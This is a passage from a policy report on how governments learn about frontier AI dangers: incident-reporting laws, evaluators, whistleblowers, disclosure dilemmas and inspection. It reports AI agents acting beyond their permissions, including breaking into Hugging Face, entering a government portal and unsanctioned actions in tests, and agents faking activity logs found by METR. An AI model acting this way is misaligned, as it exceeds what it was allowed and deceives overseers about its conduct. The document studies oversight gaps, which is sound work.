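Finally, the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to satisfy, because a break-in with limited financial damage falls far short of mass casualties. The official's conclusion is therefore defensible, though he reached it before METR's report. A company's lawyers could easily reach the same conclusion, and they would do so in private.

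A legal duty to report would not have sped up this disclosure. OpenAI traced the intrusion on 20 July and announced it the next day, while California's deadline would have been 4 August and New York's 23 July. A broader trigger for reporting would have made more difference. If the law had covered the unauthorised internet access that OpenAI staff noticed around 26 May, a 15-day deadline would have expired around 10 June, a month before the attack. The state might not have acted on the report, but someone senior at OpenAI would probably have had to read it before it was sent.

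OpenAI notified EU authorities of the incident, according to the summary of *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. The summary does not include the date of the notice or how detailed it was. At the time, EU rules did not require an independent investigation, or require OpenAI to share what it had learned with other developers.

GovAI also notes that the public has learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies and their victims, and concludes that the reporting rules have important gaps. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California committee that held the hearing, went further and said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 at all. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack.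 He was running for Congress when he said so, but OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed the earlier bill, have also called for a stronger SB 53.

Arnold and Llerena want reports about anything likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced skills in biology or hacking, and security failures. Regulators could revise the list and demand further details, and would share what they learned with federal agencies and close allies. GovAI would extend reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, as LawAI's proposal would in effect. But GovAI puts more weight on what happens afterwards, recommending independent investigations of serious cases, rules on which records developers must keep, and checks that they have fixed the fault. It also proposes testing a "safe harbor" for companies that report early and candidly,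 which resembles the reduced penalty for confessing in Kaplow and Shavell's model.

A broader trigger also causes difficulty, as the framework of Gomez and colleagues shows. Under its third question, the Hugging Face attack would probably have gone straight to international escalation, because OpenAI had lost control of its agents. Anthropic's 20 visa applications might have too, depending on what "loss of control" means.

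### Countries without a frontier developer

Most governments have no company like OpenAI within their borders and depend on reports from abroad. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules in 20 such jurisdictions as of July 2026, counting the EU as one. They looked for four elements in each reporting duty: a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for not reporting. Ten of the 20 had no reporting duty of their own. Of the 27 provisions found in the other ten, only three stated both a deadline and a consequence. Two of these were European, and the third covered AI in Brazil's courts.

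Some governments have built a channel specifically for reporting AI incidents, or plan to. The EU has created one in law and Japan in its rules for government purchases, while Kenya proposes one in a strategy it has yet to carry out. India, Israel and South Korea mostly use channels from other fields, such as cybersecurity, money laundering and financial supervision. This is practical because officials already know the companies and have powers over them. But these channels still require reports only of the events they were designed for. If an AI incident leaks no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment, there may be no duty to report it, however serious it is.

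Governments can extend existing reporting rules to cover AI. Israel's money-laundering authority tells financial companies to file a report when the use of generative AI or deepfakes raises a suspicion. India's cybersecurity agency includes AI-assisted attacks among the events that organisations must report within six hours. Neither rule would require an American developer to disclose that one of its agents had misbehaved.

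Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty in force outside the EU for a model's developer to report a serious incident. Their sample included Australia, so no Australian AI rule required OpenAI to report it when its agent entered the Medicare portal. They also found no binding duty anywhere in the sample to report a near miss. South Korea's guidance for financial companies comes closest, because it calls for a report when there is concern that an incident may occur, but it is voluntary.

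Schwab and Machado worked on both the survey and the ten-incident test, so the two support each other less than they seem to. A separate assessment of 24 countries had similar results. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a largely Chinese team, found that fewer than 30% of the countries (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

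### Promises to tell governments

Where the law does not require reporting, a government may have to rely on developers' promises. The Future of Life Institute collected these promises in November 2025. Anthropic said it would notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protection than its second safety level. Google DeepMind said it would "aim to share" information with appropriate authorities if a model reached a critical capability and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The institute found no comparable promise from OpenAI, Meta or xAI. The Chinese developer Z.ai said in a survey that it had set up contacts and a 24-hour protocol for communicating with government agencies.

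These promises could fill a gap because they concern dangerous capabilities, which most laws leave out, but they are narrow. Anthropic's covers only the American government, and Google's lets Google decide whether a risk is unmitigated and material. A company can also withdraw or rewrite its promise at any time. Several developers have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, but that agreement does not require them to tell a government.

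### How broad and how fast

The previous examples support broad triggers and short deadlines. Only the developer can see most dangers early, and if a report arrives after the harm, the government learns little that it could not read in the news. Industry groups and some officials raise three objections.

One objection is that trivial reports would overwhelm officials. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents across ten test runs, and a large developer may carry out thousands of runs. If a company had to report each action separately, officials could easily miss an important one. But large developers already have to send California a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They could report minor escapes in a similar summary and give immediate notice only when an agent reached someone else's systems, someone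 stole weights, or a model gave serious help with a weapon. Grouping incidents with the same cause, as European banks must, would further reduce the number of reports.

Legal duties can also make companies defensive. Lawyers who fear a penalty may write reports that reveal as little as possible, or advise staff not to investigate something that could trigger a reporting deadline. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company must report only what its risk assessments find, and no rule sets a minimum standard for those assessments, it has a reason to carry out fewer. India's draft approach separates reporting from punishment. A financial committee there recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach", and the government's guidelines propose an incident database with no threat of a penalty.

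California's $1 million penalty is too small to explain much defensiveness by itself. It applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so it is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, and OpenAI was spending that much every two days on searching its old records. Companies probably worry more about customers, investors and lawsuits. A fine this small also gives a company little incentive to report an incident that it expects to keep secret.

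The remaining objection is that early reports contain mistakes. Australia's first account of the OpenAI breach contained mistakes even after two weeks of checking. The usual answer is staged reporting, with a short first notice and the analysis later. Arnold and Llerena recommend this where a full report would interfere with containing the incident. The Code of Practice already uses staged reporting, and both California and New York let companies amend their first report.

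Staged reporting makes a 72-hour deadline reasonable, because a company can send the first notice without knowing the cause. It does not settle which events should start the 72 hours. It also gives the recipient more work, since someone has to read the first notice, decide whether it is urgent and chase the company for the rest. Recipients can also add delay, as when Services Australia took almost 36 hours to open OpenAI's email, about half the time New York gives companies to report.

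## Warnings from evaluators, staff and outside observers

Even a well-written reporting rule depends on the developer to notice an incident and admit to it. Evaluators who test the models, employees who build them, and outsiders who sometimes run into the results can also warn a government when the developer would rather not. But most of them need something that the developer or the state can take away.

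### Evaluators

Several governments test advanced models themselves. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this testing, and developers choose whether to take part. Anthropic and OpenAI have given it models to test before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank wary of giving the government power over releases. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give the government early access too.

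Unlike other outsiders, an evaluator can see how a model behaves before its release. But it can test only the version the company provides, for as long as the company allows. The best evidence that a government evaluator can raise an alarm comes from Britain, where the AI Security Institute promptly reported what AI agents had done without permission in its own tests in July 2026.

Compulsory testing would still have weaknesses. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework that would require a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could not block the release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If developers submitted ten models and CAISI had the staff to test only four by the deadline, the other six could be released untested. A government could therefore disable the check by cutting CAISI's budget, without changing the law.

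Outside evaluators can see more when they work inside a company. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting them do so, and OpenAI promised to match it. METR and Redwood Research had already tried a similar arrangement at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. METR discovered that the agents had faked activity logs, but OpenAI had limited the review to one week of events.

### Anthropic's draft bill

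Anthropic has proposed giving evaluators a legal duty to warn the government. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and its models. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

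The 72 hours start when the evaluator completes its assessment, according to *Anthropic đề xuất cơ chế đình chỉ các mô hình AI*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai. If so, an evaluator that found something alarming in the first week of a two-month assessment could withhold the finding for the rest of the assessment. The word "imminent" may also exclude a danger found before release, since nobody outside the company can use the model yet. That would be a serious gap, because a warning is most useful before release.

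After an alert, the department could act only on a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* explains that the department would still have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and that no other federal agency could suspend it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators and would have to consider the harm to the developer.

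Anthropic has some reason to want limits on the government. The Trump administration put export controls on two of Anthropic's models and lifted them only around the end of June (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

The choice of evaluator is another weakness. A developer could pay its evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, and evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Suppose five evaluators had a 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% chance of catching a danger. The chance of catching it would be 70% if an official assigned an evaluator at random, but 50% if the developer picked the laxest. The rival FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, has standards for evaluators.

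Bullock also credits the draft with employing evaluators continuously and with having better provisions on their access to information than the FRONTIER Act. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces his comment in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, says the company is still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping". Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the evaluator a developer picks would probably be the government's only observer inside the company.

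The draft would also override some state rules on independent evaluation and incident reporting, so if the evaluator failed, California and New York might not hear about the danger either. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has promised to rewrite this part. Any law that passes may look quite different, because Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

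### Employees

Employees know things that evaluators never see, including which tests a company decided not to run. They can lose a great deal by speaking up. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, putting nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, note that the law had offered him little protection.

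Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer has broken the law, but a company can create a serious AI risk without doing anything illegal. Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

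California's SB 53 fills part of the gap. As Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill, the protection covers reports of "specific and substantial dangers" from catastrophic risk as well as violations of the act. But it applies only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. A contractor or an engineer on another team would have to rely on older laws. The attorney general will publish anonymised summaries of these reports from 2027, so it is too early to say whether the law works.

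In November 2025 the European AI Office opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. People can submit reports and answer follow-up questions anonymously. Since August 2026 European law has also protected people from retaliation for reporting such breaches. An employee in San Francisco could use the tool, but would find it hard to enforce that protection against an American employer.

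A pending federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover more people than SB 53. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report breaches of federal law, security weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. He tried to pass it in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block, but it has not passed.

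A protected employee also needs somebody to take the concern seriously. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, staff who disagree with a safety decision can take their objection to a three-person panel, ideally from outside their own chain of command, and can appeal if they lose. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends a similar process for AI, in which a colleague could speak for an employee who wanted to stay anonymous. Most government agencies forbid retaliation, but fear of it has often kept staff from using such channels.

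### When the state wants silence

Whistleblower laws depend on the government wanting to hear the warning. If it runs the project itself, or wants to protect a favoured company, the protected way to report is to tell officials who have a reason to hide the danger. SB 53 does not protect an employee who goes to a journalist or a foreign government instead, and if the information is classified, telling either of them is usually a crime.

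Hastings-Woodhouse examined how American law would apply to an AI project under direct government control. The Office of Special Counsel, which handles complaints from federal whistleblowers, says it is "untested" whether the law covers people who use official dissent channels. Contractors are protected if they report "a substantial and specific danger" to the public, but such a danger is hard to prove when experts disagree about how dangerous a model is. One remedy would be to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. This would help against a vindictive manager, but less against a government determined to keep a secret, because the government also controls the prosecutors.

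Democracies punish such disclosures too. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's secret nuclear plant, gave photographs of it to a British newspaper. Israeli agents lured him to Rome and abducted him, and a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. The newspaper still published his account. Jiang Yanyong's warning about SARS in Beijing also had an effect because he took it to journalists. A foreign government can do little to protect someone who is still inside the country, but it can give them a secure way to make contact, and it can check what they say.

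### Outside observers

People with no ties to the developer are harder to put under pressure, but they usually see less.

| Source | What it can see | Who can silence or blind it |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | Traces that an agent leaves on their systems | The victims themselves, if they keep poor logs or fear embarrassment |
| Independent researchers | The behaviour of released models | The developer, by closing their accounts |
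| Incident databases | Mostly what the press has reported | Their funders, and governments that control the press |
| Chip and data-centre data | The amount of computing, but not its purpose | States that hide chips or refuse inspections |
| Foreign intelligence | Potentially internal documents and conversations | The agency's own government, by keeping the findings secret |

Victims can detect an intruding agent independently, as Hugging Face did, but they can also miss it, as Services Australia did.

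The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor are public records of AI incidents. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) points out that both rely mainly on media reports, which probably cover a small fraction of incidents. Governments can use these databases to find patterns across many small cases, but will rarely learn from them about something that has not already been in the news.

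Croxton and colleagues therefore proposed a national reporting hub costing $10–25 million a year. Companies, researchers and the public could report to it in confidence, much as American aviation staff report safety problems to NASA instead of their regulator. In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill with a voluntary reporting system, according to Lau and colleagues. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI says voluntary reports from AI companies have "proven insufficient". Voluntary reporting might work better for people who have no incident of their own to hide.

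Outside observers can count AI chips more easily than AI incidents. *The Closing Window* notes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI chips, measured by performance, and that a few factories make nearly all the best ones. Observers could therefore use sales records and satellite images to locate many of the data centres able to train a frontier model. But smuggled chips may leave no formal records, and states may refuse inspections of military sites.

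Counting chips is also a better way to detect a model being trained than a model being used. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while the finished model can run on a few, so an observer who spotted the training might never find a stolen copy. The computing needed to reach a given capability is also falling, by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year according to estimates cited in *The Closing Window*. A project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 33,000 next year at the slowest rate and about 1,700 at the fastest. Counting chips cannot show whether a model is dangerous, so governments can mainly use it to decide where to ask questions.

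Intelligence agencies can look for researchers as well as chips. *The Closing Window* argues that so few researchers can advance the frontier that a government might struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret programme without anyone noticing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and inferred that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb. Agencies can also intercept messages or recruit an insider. But they may keep what they learn to themselves, as the CIA did after Kyshtym, and a government that relies on secret evidence will find it hard to convince anyone else.

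### From the finder to someone who can act

Evaluators, staff and outside observers also need someone to report to. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes a system modeled on cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program often tells the maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. Developers, evaluators and independent researchers would report dual-use AI capabilities to a government coordinator, which would alert defenders before the capabilities became public. Agencies could then secure likely targets, developers could restrict the model, and companies that rent out computing power could tighten security and keep records.

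*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* assumes that evaluators can recognise a dangerous capability and does not address how. It warns that unclear definitions could lead to too many reports, or to too few because companies may doubt whether the law protects what they send. No government has built the full system, although in July 2026 the White House announced "Gold Eagle", a clearing house for cybersecurity problems that AI discovers. The proposal covers only American companies and agencies, so it includes no step for warning other countries.

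A former head of CISA, the American cyber-defence agency, argues in Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026) that some findings look minor until somebody puts them together, citing the scattered warnings before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The article proposes a weekly council at which developers and security officials would compare incidents, near misses and new capabilities. The council's assessment would go to one senior White House official with the authority to order more tests or start an emergency response. The council could combine weak evidence well, but its evidence about American models would depend heavily on what the developers chose to share.

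For the most urgent findings, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes adapting CRITIC, a system set up in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence to the US president and other senior officials. According to a declassified CIA report, such messages had taken nine and a half hours to reach the White House, and CRITIC cut this to less than an hour in its first year. According to a 1979 description, any government official could write a message, but only the National Security Agency could transmit it. An automated system then delivered it to every recipient at once, ahead of less urgent traffic. The State Department still runs exercises that aim to deliver a message in under ten minutes.

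Hastings-Woodhouse designed the AI version for a government-run project whose contractors would be allowed to write messages. But an evaluator at a private company would first have to find an official with access to the system.

An invented case illustrates the coordinated and urgent routes. An outside evaluator starts testing a model 30 days before its planned release. On the first day, the model finds and exploits an unknown flaw in software that controls water treatment plants. The coordinated route uses the 72-hour limit in Anthropic's draft, counted from the end of the assessment. The urgent route allows an hour for transmission, in line with CRITIC's early record. The other times are guesses.

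| Step | Coordinated disclosure | CRITIC-style alert |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator repeats the test and judges the result serious | 2 days | 2 days |
| Evaluator finishes the rest of the assessment | 8 days | Does not wait |
| Evaluator makes the report | 3 days | 4 hours, to find an official who can write the message |
| Report reaches agencies that can act | 2 days, while the coordinator sorts it | 1 hour |
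| Agencies rerun the test and confirm the result | 5 days | 5 days |
| Software maker fixes the flaw | 14 days | 14 days |
| Total | 34 days | 21 days and 5 hours |

If the developer keeps to its schedule, the coordinated route produces a fix four days after the release, and the urgent route produces one almost nine days before it. Only about two of the 13 days saved come from faster transmission; the rest come from reporting before the assessment is complete. If the evaluator sent the coordinator a short notice one day after confirming the result, the coordinated route would take 24 days and also produce a fix before the release. An emergency channel would matter more if a model were already escaping and a delay of hours mattered. Neither route includes a warning to other countries whose water plants use the same software.

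### Access by permission

Both timelines begin with an evaluator running the right test. The developer could have prevented this by withholding its most capable version, ruling out cyber tests or choosing a different evaluator. The main objection to relying on these sources is that none of them is yet as independent as a radiation detector. The detector at Forsmark worked without Soviet cooperation, whereas evaluators need access to the model and employees depend on the developer for their jobs. Victims' logs are the nearest equivalent, but they record only dangers that have already reached the outside world. Evaluators are more like the test-ban stations inside Russia, some of which stopped sending data days after the explosion at Nyonoksa.

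A law could give evaluators the right to test internal models, have an official assign the evaluators, and ban contracts that stop them from reporting a danger. But it would bind only developers in the jurisdiction of the country that passed it, and a government could exempt its own projects. A smaller step would be to require evaluators to announce when a developer refuses them access or cuts it short. They would not have to reveal anything about the model, and other governments would know which developers to ask about, though some refusals would have innocent reasons, such as protecting trade secrets.

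## What governments and companies withhold, and why

Governments and companies give several reasons for not disclosing a danger. Companies that refuse access, for example, often cite trade secrets. Some of these reasons protect the public, but others mainly protect the government or company itself.

### Reasons for silence

Governments often learn of a danger from spies, intercepted messages or satellites, and a warning can reveal these methods to the people being watched. *Secrets in Global Governance* (Carnegie and Carson, 2020) reports that during the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs that alerted Serbian leaders, who could then destroy mass graves and scatter the evidence.

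Military and security uses of AI fall outside many of the rules that might require a warning. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI does not cover national defence. The American government's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security came with a classified annex. If a military AI agent exceeded its limits, other governments might never hear of it, even if hospitals and banks used the same underlying model.

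In a dispute with the European Union over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to provide details of its shipbuilders' costs, arguing that competitors would benefit from these trade secrets. As Carnegie and Carson point out in a 2018 draft of their book, the refusal left the EU unable to tell whether South Korea was protecting its companies or hiding a breach of trade rules.

Companies also withhold information to avoid legal liability. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers while a regulator was investigating the company over an earlier breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and concealed the theft for a year. A jury later convicted its former security chief of obstructing the investigation.

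Withholding news that moves markets is harder to judge. In October 2008 the Bank of England lent two failing banks, HBOS and RBS, up to £61.6 billion and did not tell the public until November 2009. The secrecy probably helped prevent a run on the banks, but it also meant that shareholders in another bank, Lloyds, voted to take over HBOS without knowing about the loans.

Technical details of a security flaw can help an attacker, which is one reason to withhold them. In June 2017 Google researchers told chipmakers about serious flaws, later named Meltdown and Spectre, in most modern processors. Intel told some large customers, reportedly including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, but American cybersecurity officials learned of the flaws only when the news leaked in January 2018. Keeping the flaws out of the press gave engineers time to fix them, but this doesn't explain why Intel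 didn't tell the officials.

Governments also fear helping a rival. In the 1990s China asked the United States for technology that prevents the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing details of American weapons, although an unauthorised launch would have endangered Americans too.

The same reason can protect the public in one case and only the holder in another.

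| Reason | Secrecy protects the public if | It protects only the holder if |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence sources | The agency needs the source to keep watching the danger | The target already knows about the source |
| Military use | An enemy could exploit the weakness | The failure would embarrass a ministry |
| Trade secrets | The details would let others build something dangerous | Competitors would win customers |
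| Legal liability | Investigators need staff to speak freely | The company wants to avoid paying victims |
| Market-sensitive news | Publication could start a run on a sound bank | Investors would pay less for the shares |
| Help to attackers | Nobody has fixed the flaw yet | Customers would learn how long the fix took |
| Fear of helping a rival | The rival could build a weapon with the information | The government would lose prestige |

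A rough test of a reason for secrecy is whether it would apply equally to good news. A satellite's abilities need protecting whether its pictures show a violation or an empty field, whereas fear of lawsuits applies only to bad news. It also helps to ask exactly whom the information must be kept from. In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about the design of its technology. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that executives had told staff and the board but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the intruder had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual with no link to a foreign government. Those are reasons to think the FBI did not need to know, but they don't show that a confidential call would have harmed anyone.

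### A body that can keep secrets

Carnegie and Carson call information "sensitive" if publishing it would let others change their behaviour in ways that harm the state or company that disclosed it. A state faces a "disclosure dilemma" if publishing sensitive information would also help to enforce a rule. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries to stop Pakistan, but they withheld what they knew.

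After the United States revealed its intelligence about Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, the director of the CIA circulated a damage assessment concluding that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection. Carnegie and Carson found the assessment in the archives.

Carnegie and Carson propose giving the evidence to an international organisation that can keep it secret. The organisation checks the evidence and publishes its conclusions, so other governments get an independent judgement without seeing the source. This works only if states trust the organisation's security and impartiality. The tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia gained this trust by adopting rules to protect confidential information. The United States had been reluctant to share classified evidence, but then supplied intelligence that helped the tribunal indict Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president.

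The statistical evidence concerns the IAEA. *Nuclear Proliferation* (Carnegie and Carson, 2020), a chapter of the book, combines new data on intelligence given to the agency with an analysis of every known case of nuclear proliferation. It finds that making the agency better able to protect intelligence led states to share more of it and reduced the number of suspected nuclear facilities. Carnegie and Carson had published the same finding in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), whose replication data include documents from the CIA, the IAEA and several historical archives.

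The finding about sharing is more convincing than the finding about facilities. The IAEA strengthened its handling of intelligence mainly after inspectors discovered Iraq's hidden nuclear programme in 1991. The Cold War was also ending and the agency was gaining other powers, and either change could have reduced the number of suspected sites. A fall could also mean that states were hiding sites better. Even the data on sharing are incomplete, because agencies keep much of their sharing secret and archives release only some records.

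In February 1993 the IAEA showed its governing board American satellite photographs of two sites where North Korea appeared to be hiding nuclear waste. The photographs persuaded the board to demand access, but North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA could not make North Korea open the sites.

A secure organisation still depends on what its members choose to share. A state can hand over evidence against its enemies and withhold evidence against its friends, which lets it influence whom the organisation investigates. Secrecy is also imperfect. One official told Carnegie and Carson that member states expected a few governments known for cyber-espionage to get into some of the organisation's systems. States shared information anyway because most other governments and private groups could not see it.

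Governments sometimes stay silent for reasons other than protecting their sources. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight’s Harsh Glare*, argue that publicising violations can weaken a rule by showing how many states break it and how dangerous the violators are. According to slides for an early version, Carnegie and Carson (2014), a government would stay silent for this reason when publicity would not make the violator comply and other states might respond by breaking the rule too. A government that learned of a reckless AI project abroad could likewise stay silent if it feared that the news would make other countries speed up.

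### When inspection reveals too much

A government that doubts a warning or a denial will want to check for itself. The other side may refuse even if it has nothing forbidden to hide, as Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but the more they see, the more they learn that could help in an attack.

In their model, one state promises not to build a weapon and its rival watches for cheating. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the promise holds if

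[λ + τ(1 − λ)]R ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a secret attempt to build the weapon succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. R is the largest reward the rival can offer for keeping the promise, G is what the state gains if it gets the weapon, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the state can expect to lose by cheating, because the rival will withdraw it if it detects the attempt or if the weapon appears.

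Suppose λ is 0.2, R is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. The right side is 7 and the left side is 2 + 8τ, so the rival needs at least a 62.5% chance of detecting the attempt. Suppose also that any inspection with more than a 50% chance of detecting the attempt would reveal enough about the state's defences to make an attack worthwhile. Then no level of inspection satisfies both sides, and they reach no agreement. If the state could move its other secrets elsewhere and raise that limit to 80%, any level between 62.5% and 80% would work.

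Iraq is their clearest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. The most contentious sites were Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of a security service that had concealed the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials mistook the obstruction for evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war.

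Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in negotiations between the world wars and during the Cold War. The arms races in their three settings together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, which shows how important the cases are, but not how much of that spending fear of inspection caused. They chose settings that vary widely in period and weapons, so the cases show that the problem is widespread but can't show exactly how common it is.

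For AI, the severity of the problem depends on what inspectors ask to see.

| Access | What it could establish | What else it reveals | Less revealing check | What that check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | What the model can do | The whole model | Inspectors question the model on the developer's own computers | A more capable version kept elsewhere |
| Detailed test results | Whether the developer judged the danger correctly | Ways to get dangerous help from the model | A summary of the methods and scores | Tests that the developer ran badly or left out |
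| Data centres | How much computing is going on | Other customers, the building's layout and its security | Electricity records and counts of chips | What the chips are computing |

Coe and Vaynman note that making nuclear material needs a few large plants, while turning it into a bomb can happen quickly in a small building. Training a frontier model resembles making the material, and running a finished model resembles building the bomb. Inspectors could therefore confirm that a data centre exists without learning many secrets, but they would need much more access to tell whether someone there was running a stolen model.

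Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that arms control is hardest for technologies whose military uses look like civilian ones and that are deeply embedded in both the armed forces and the economy. AI has both features. An inspector looking for a military project on a commercial cloud service might also see the work of thousands of unrelated customers.

A narrower inspection could avoid some of this. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, suggests negotiating minimum safety and security standards, then auditing whether everyone with very large amounts of computing power meets them. An auditor would not need to handle a company's weights to check that the company restricts access to them. The auditor would still learn a lot about the company's defences, so a rival government's staff would be a poor choice.

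### Partial remedies

Intelligence agencies often remove the details of how they know something before they share it. Carnegie and Carson identify two problems with this. The recipient may be unable to use what remains. For example, peacekeepers who hear only that one side broke a ceasefire have nothing to investigate. The message also becomes little more than an unsupported claim from a sender that usually has a stake in the outcome.

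Cybersecurity teams use the Traffic Light Protocol to label how widely information may be shared. "Red" information is only for the individuals who receive it, "amber" is for their organisation and clients who need it, "green" is for a wider professional community, and "clear" is for anyone. The labels are quick to apply, but they rely on trust and can stop a warning from reaching the person who needs it. For example, an official who receives a red message about a flaw in hospital software needs the sender's permission to pass it to the hospital.

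Many industries have centres where companies exchange warnings about cyberattacks, often without naming the victim. American banks set one up in 1999, and the White House proposed one for AI in July 2025. Companies that don't belong may miss the warnings, and members share less if they fear being sued. A 2015 American law protects companies from lawsuits for sharing certain information about cyber threats, but Congress let it lapse for six weeks in the autumn of 2025.

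Governments can also withhold information from companies. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts and leaders in industry and government to rank ways of making AI more secure. Respondents ranked better sharing of information about threats and incidents second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage. The report calls on governments to give AI laboratories classified intelligence about threats. Some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services, though they have less to gain from this proposal than from the ones about audits.

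In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI developers, signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws in models and their safeguards, attempts to steal or tamper with models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the first stage. The Forum claims that the agreement has already led to concrete safety improvements.

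The Forum has published few details for outsiders to check this claim, and in November 2025 the Future of Life Institute said it was unclear how the agreement was being implemented and used. The institute also found no public evidence that xAI, which is not a member, systematically shares such information with other companies. Members can use what they learn only for listed purposes, such as improving safeguards or preparing for incidents, and warning a government is not one of them. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments. If a company learned through the Forum that a competitor's model was dangerous, it might be unsure whether it could tell anyone outside the Forum.

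The Forum argues that companies will share less if doing so triggers a duty to report. That is probably true, but without such a duty, a company could tell its competitors about a danger before it told any government. A rule could avoid this by basing the duty on the incident, so that a company would have to make the same report whether or not it had told the Forum.

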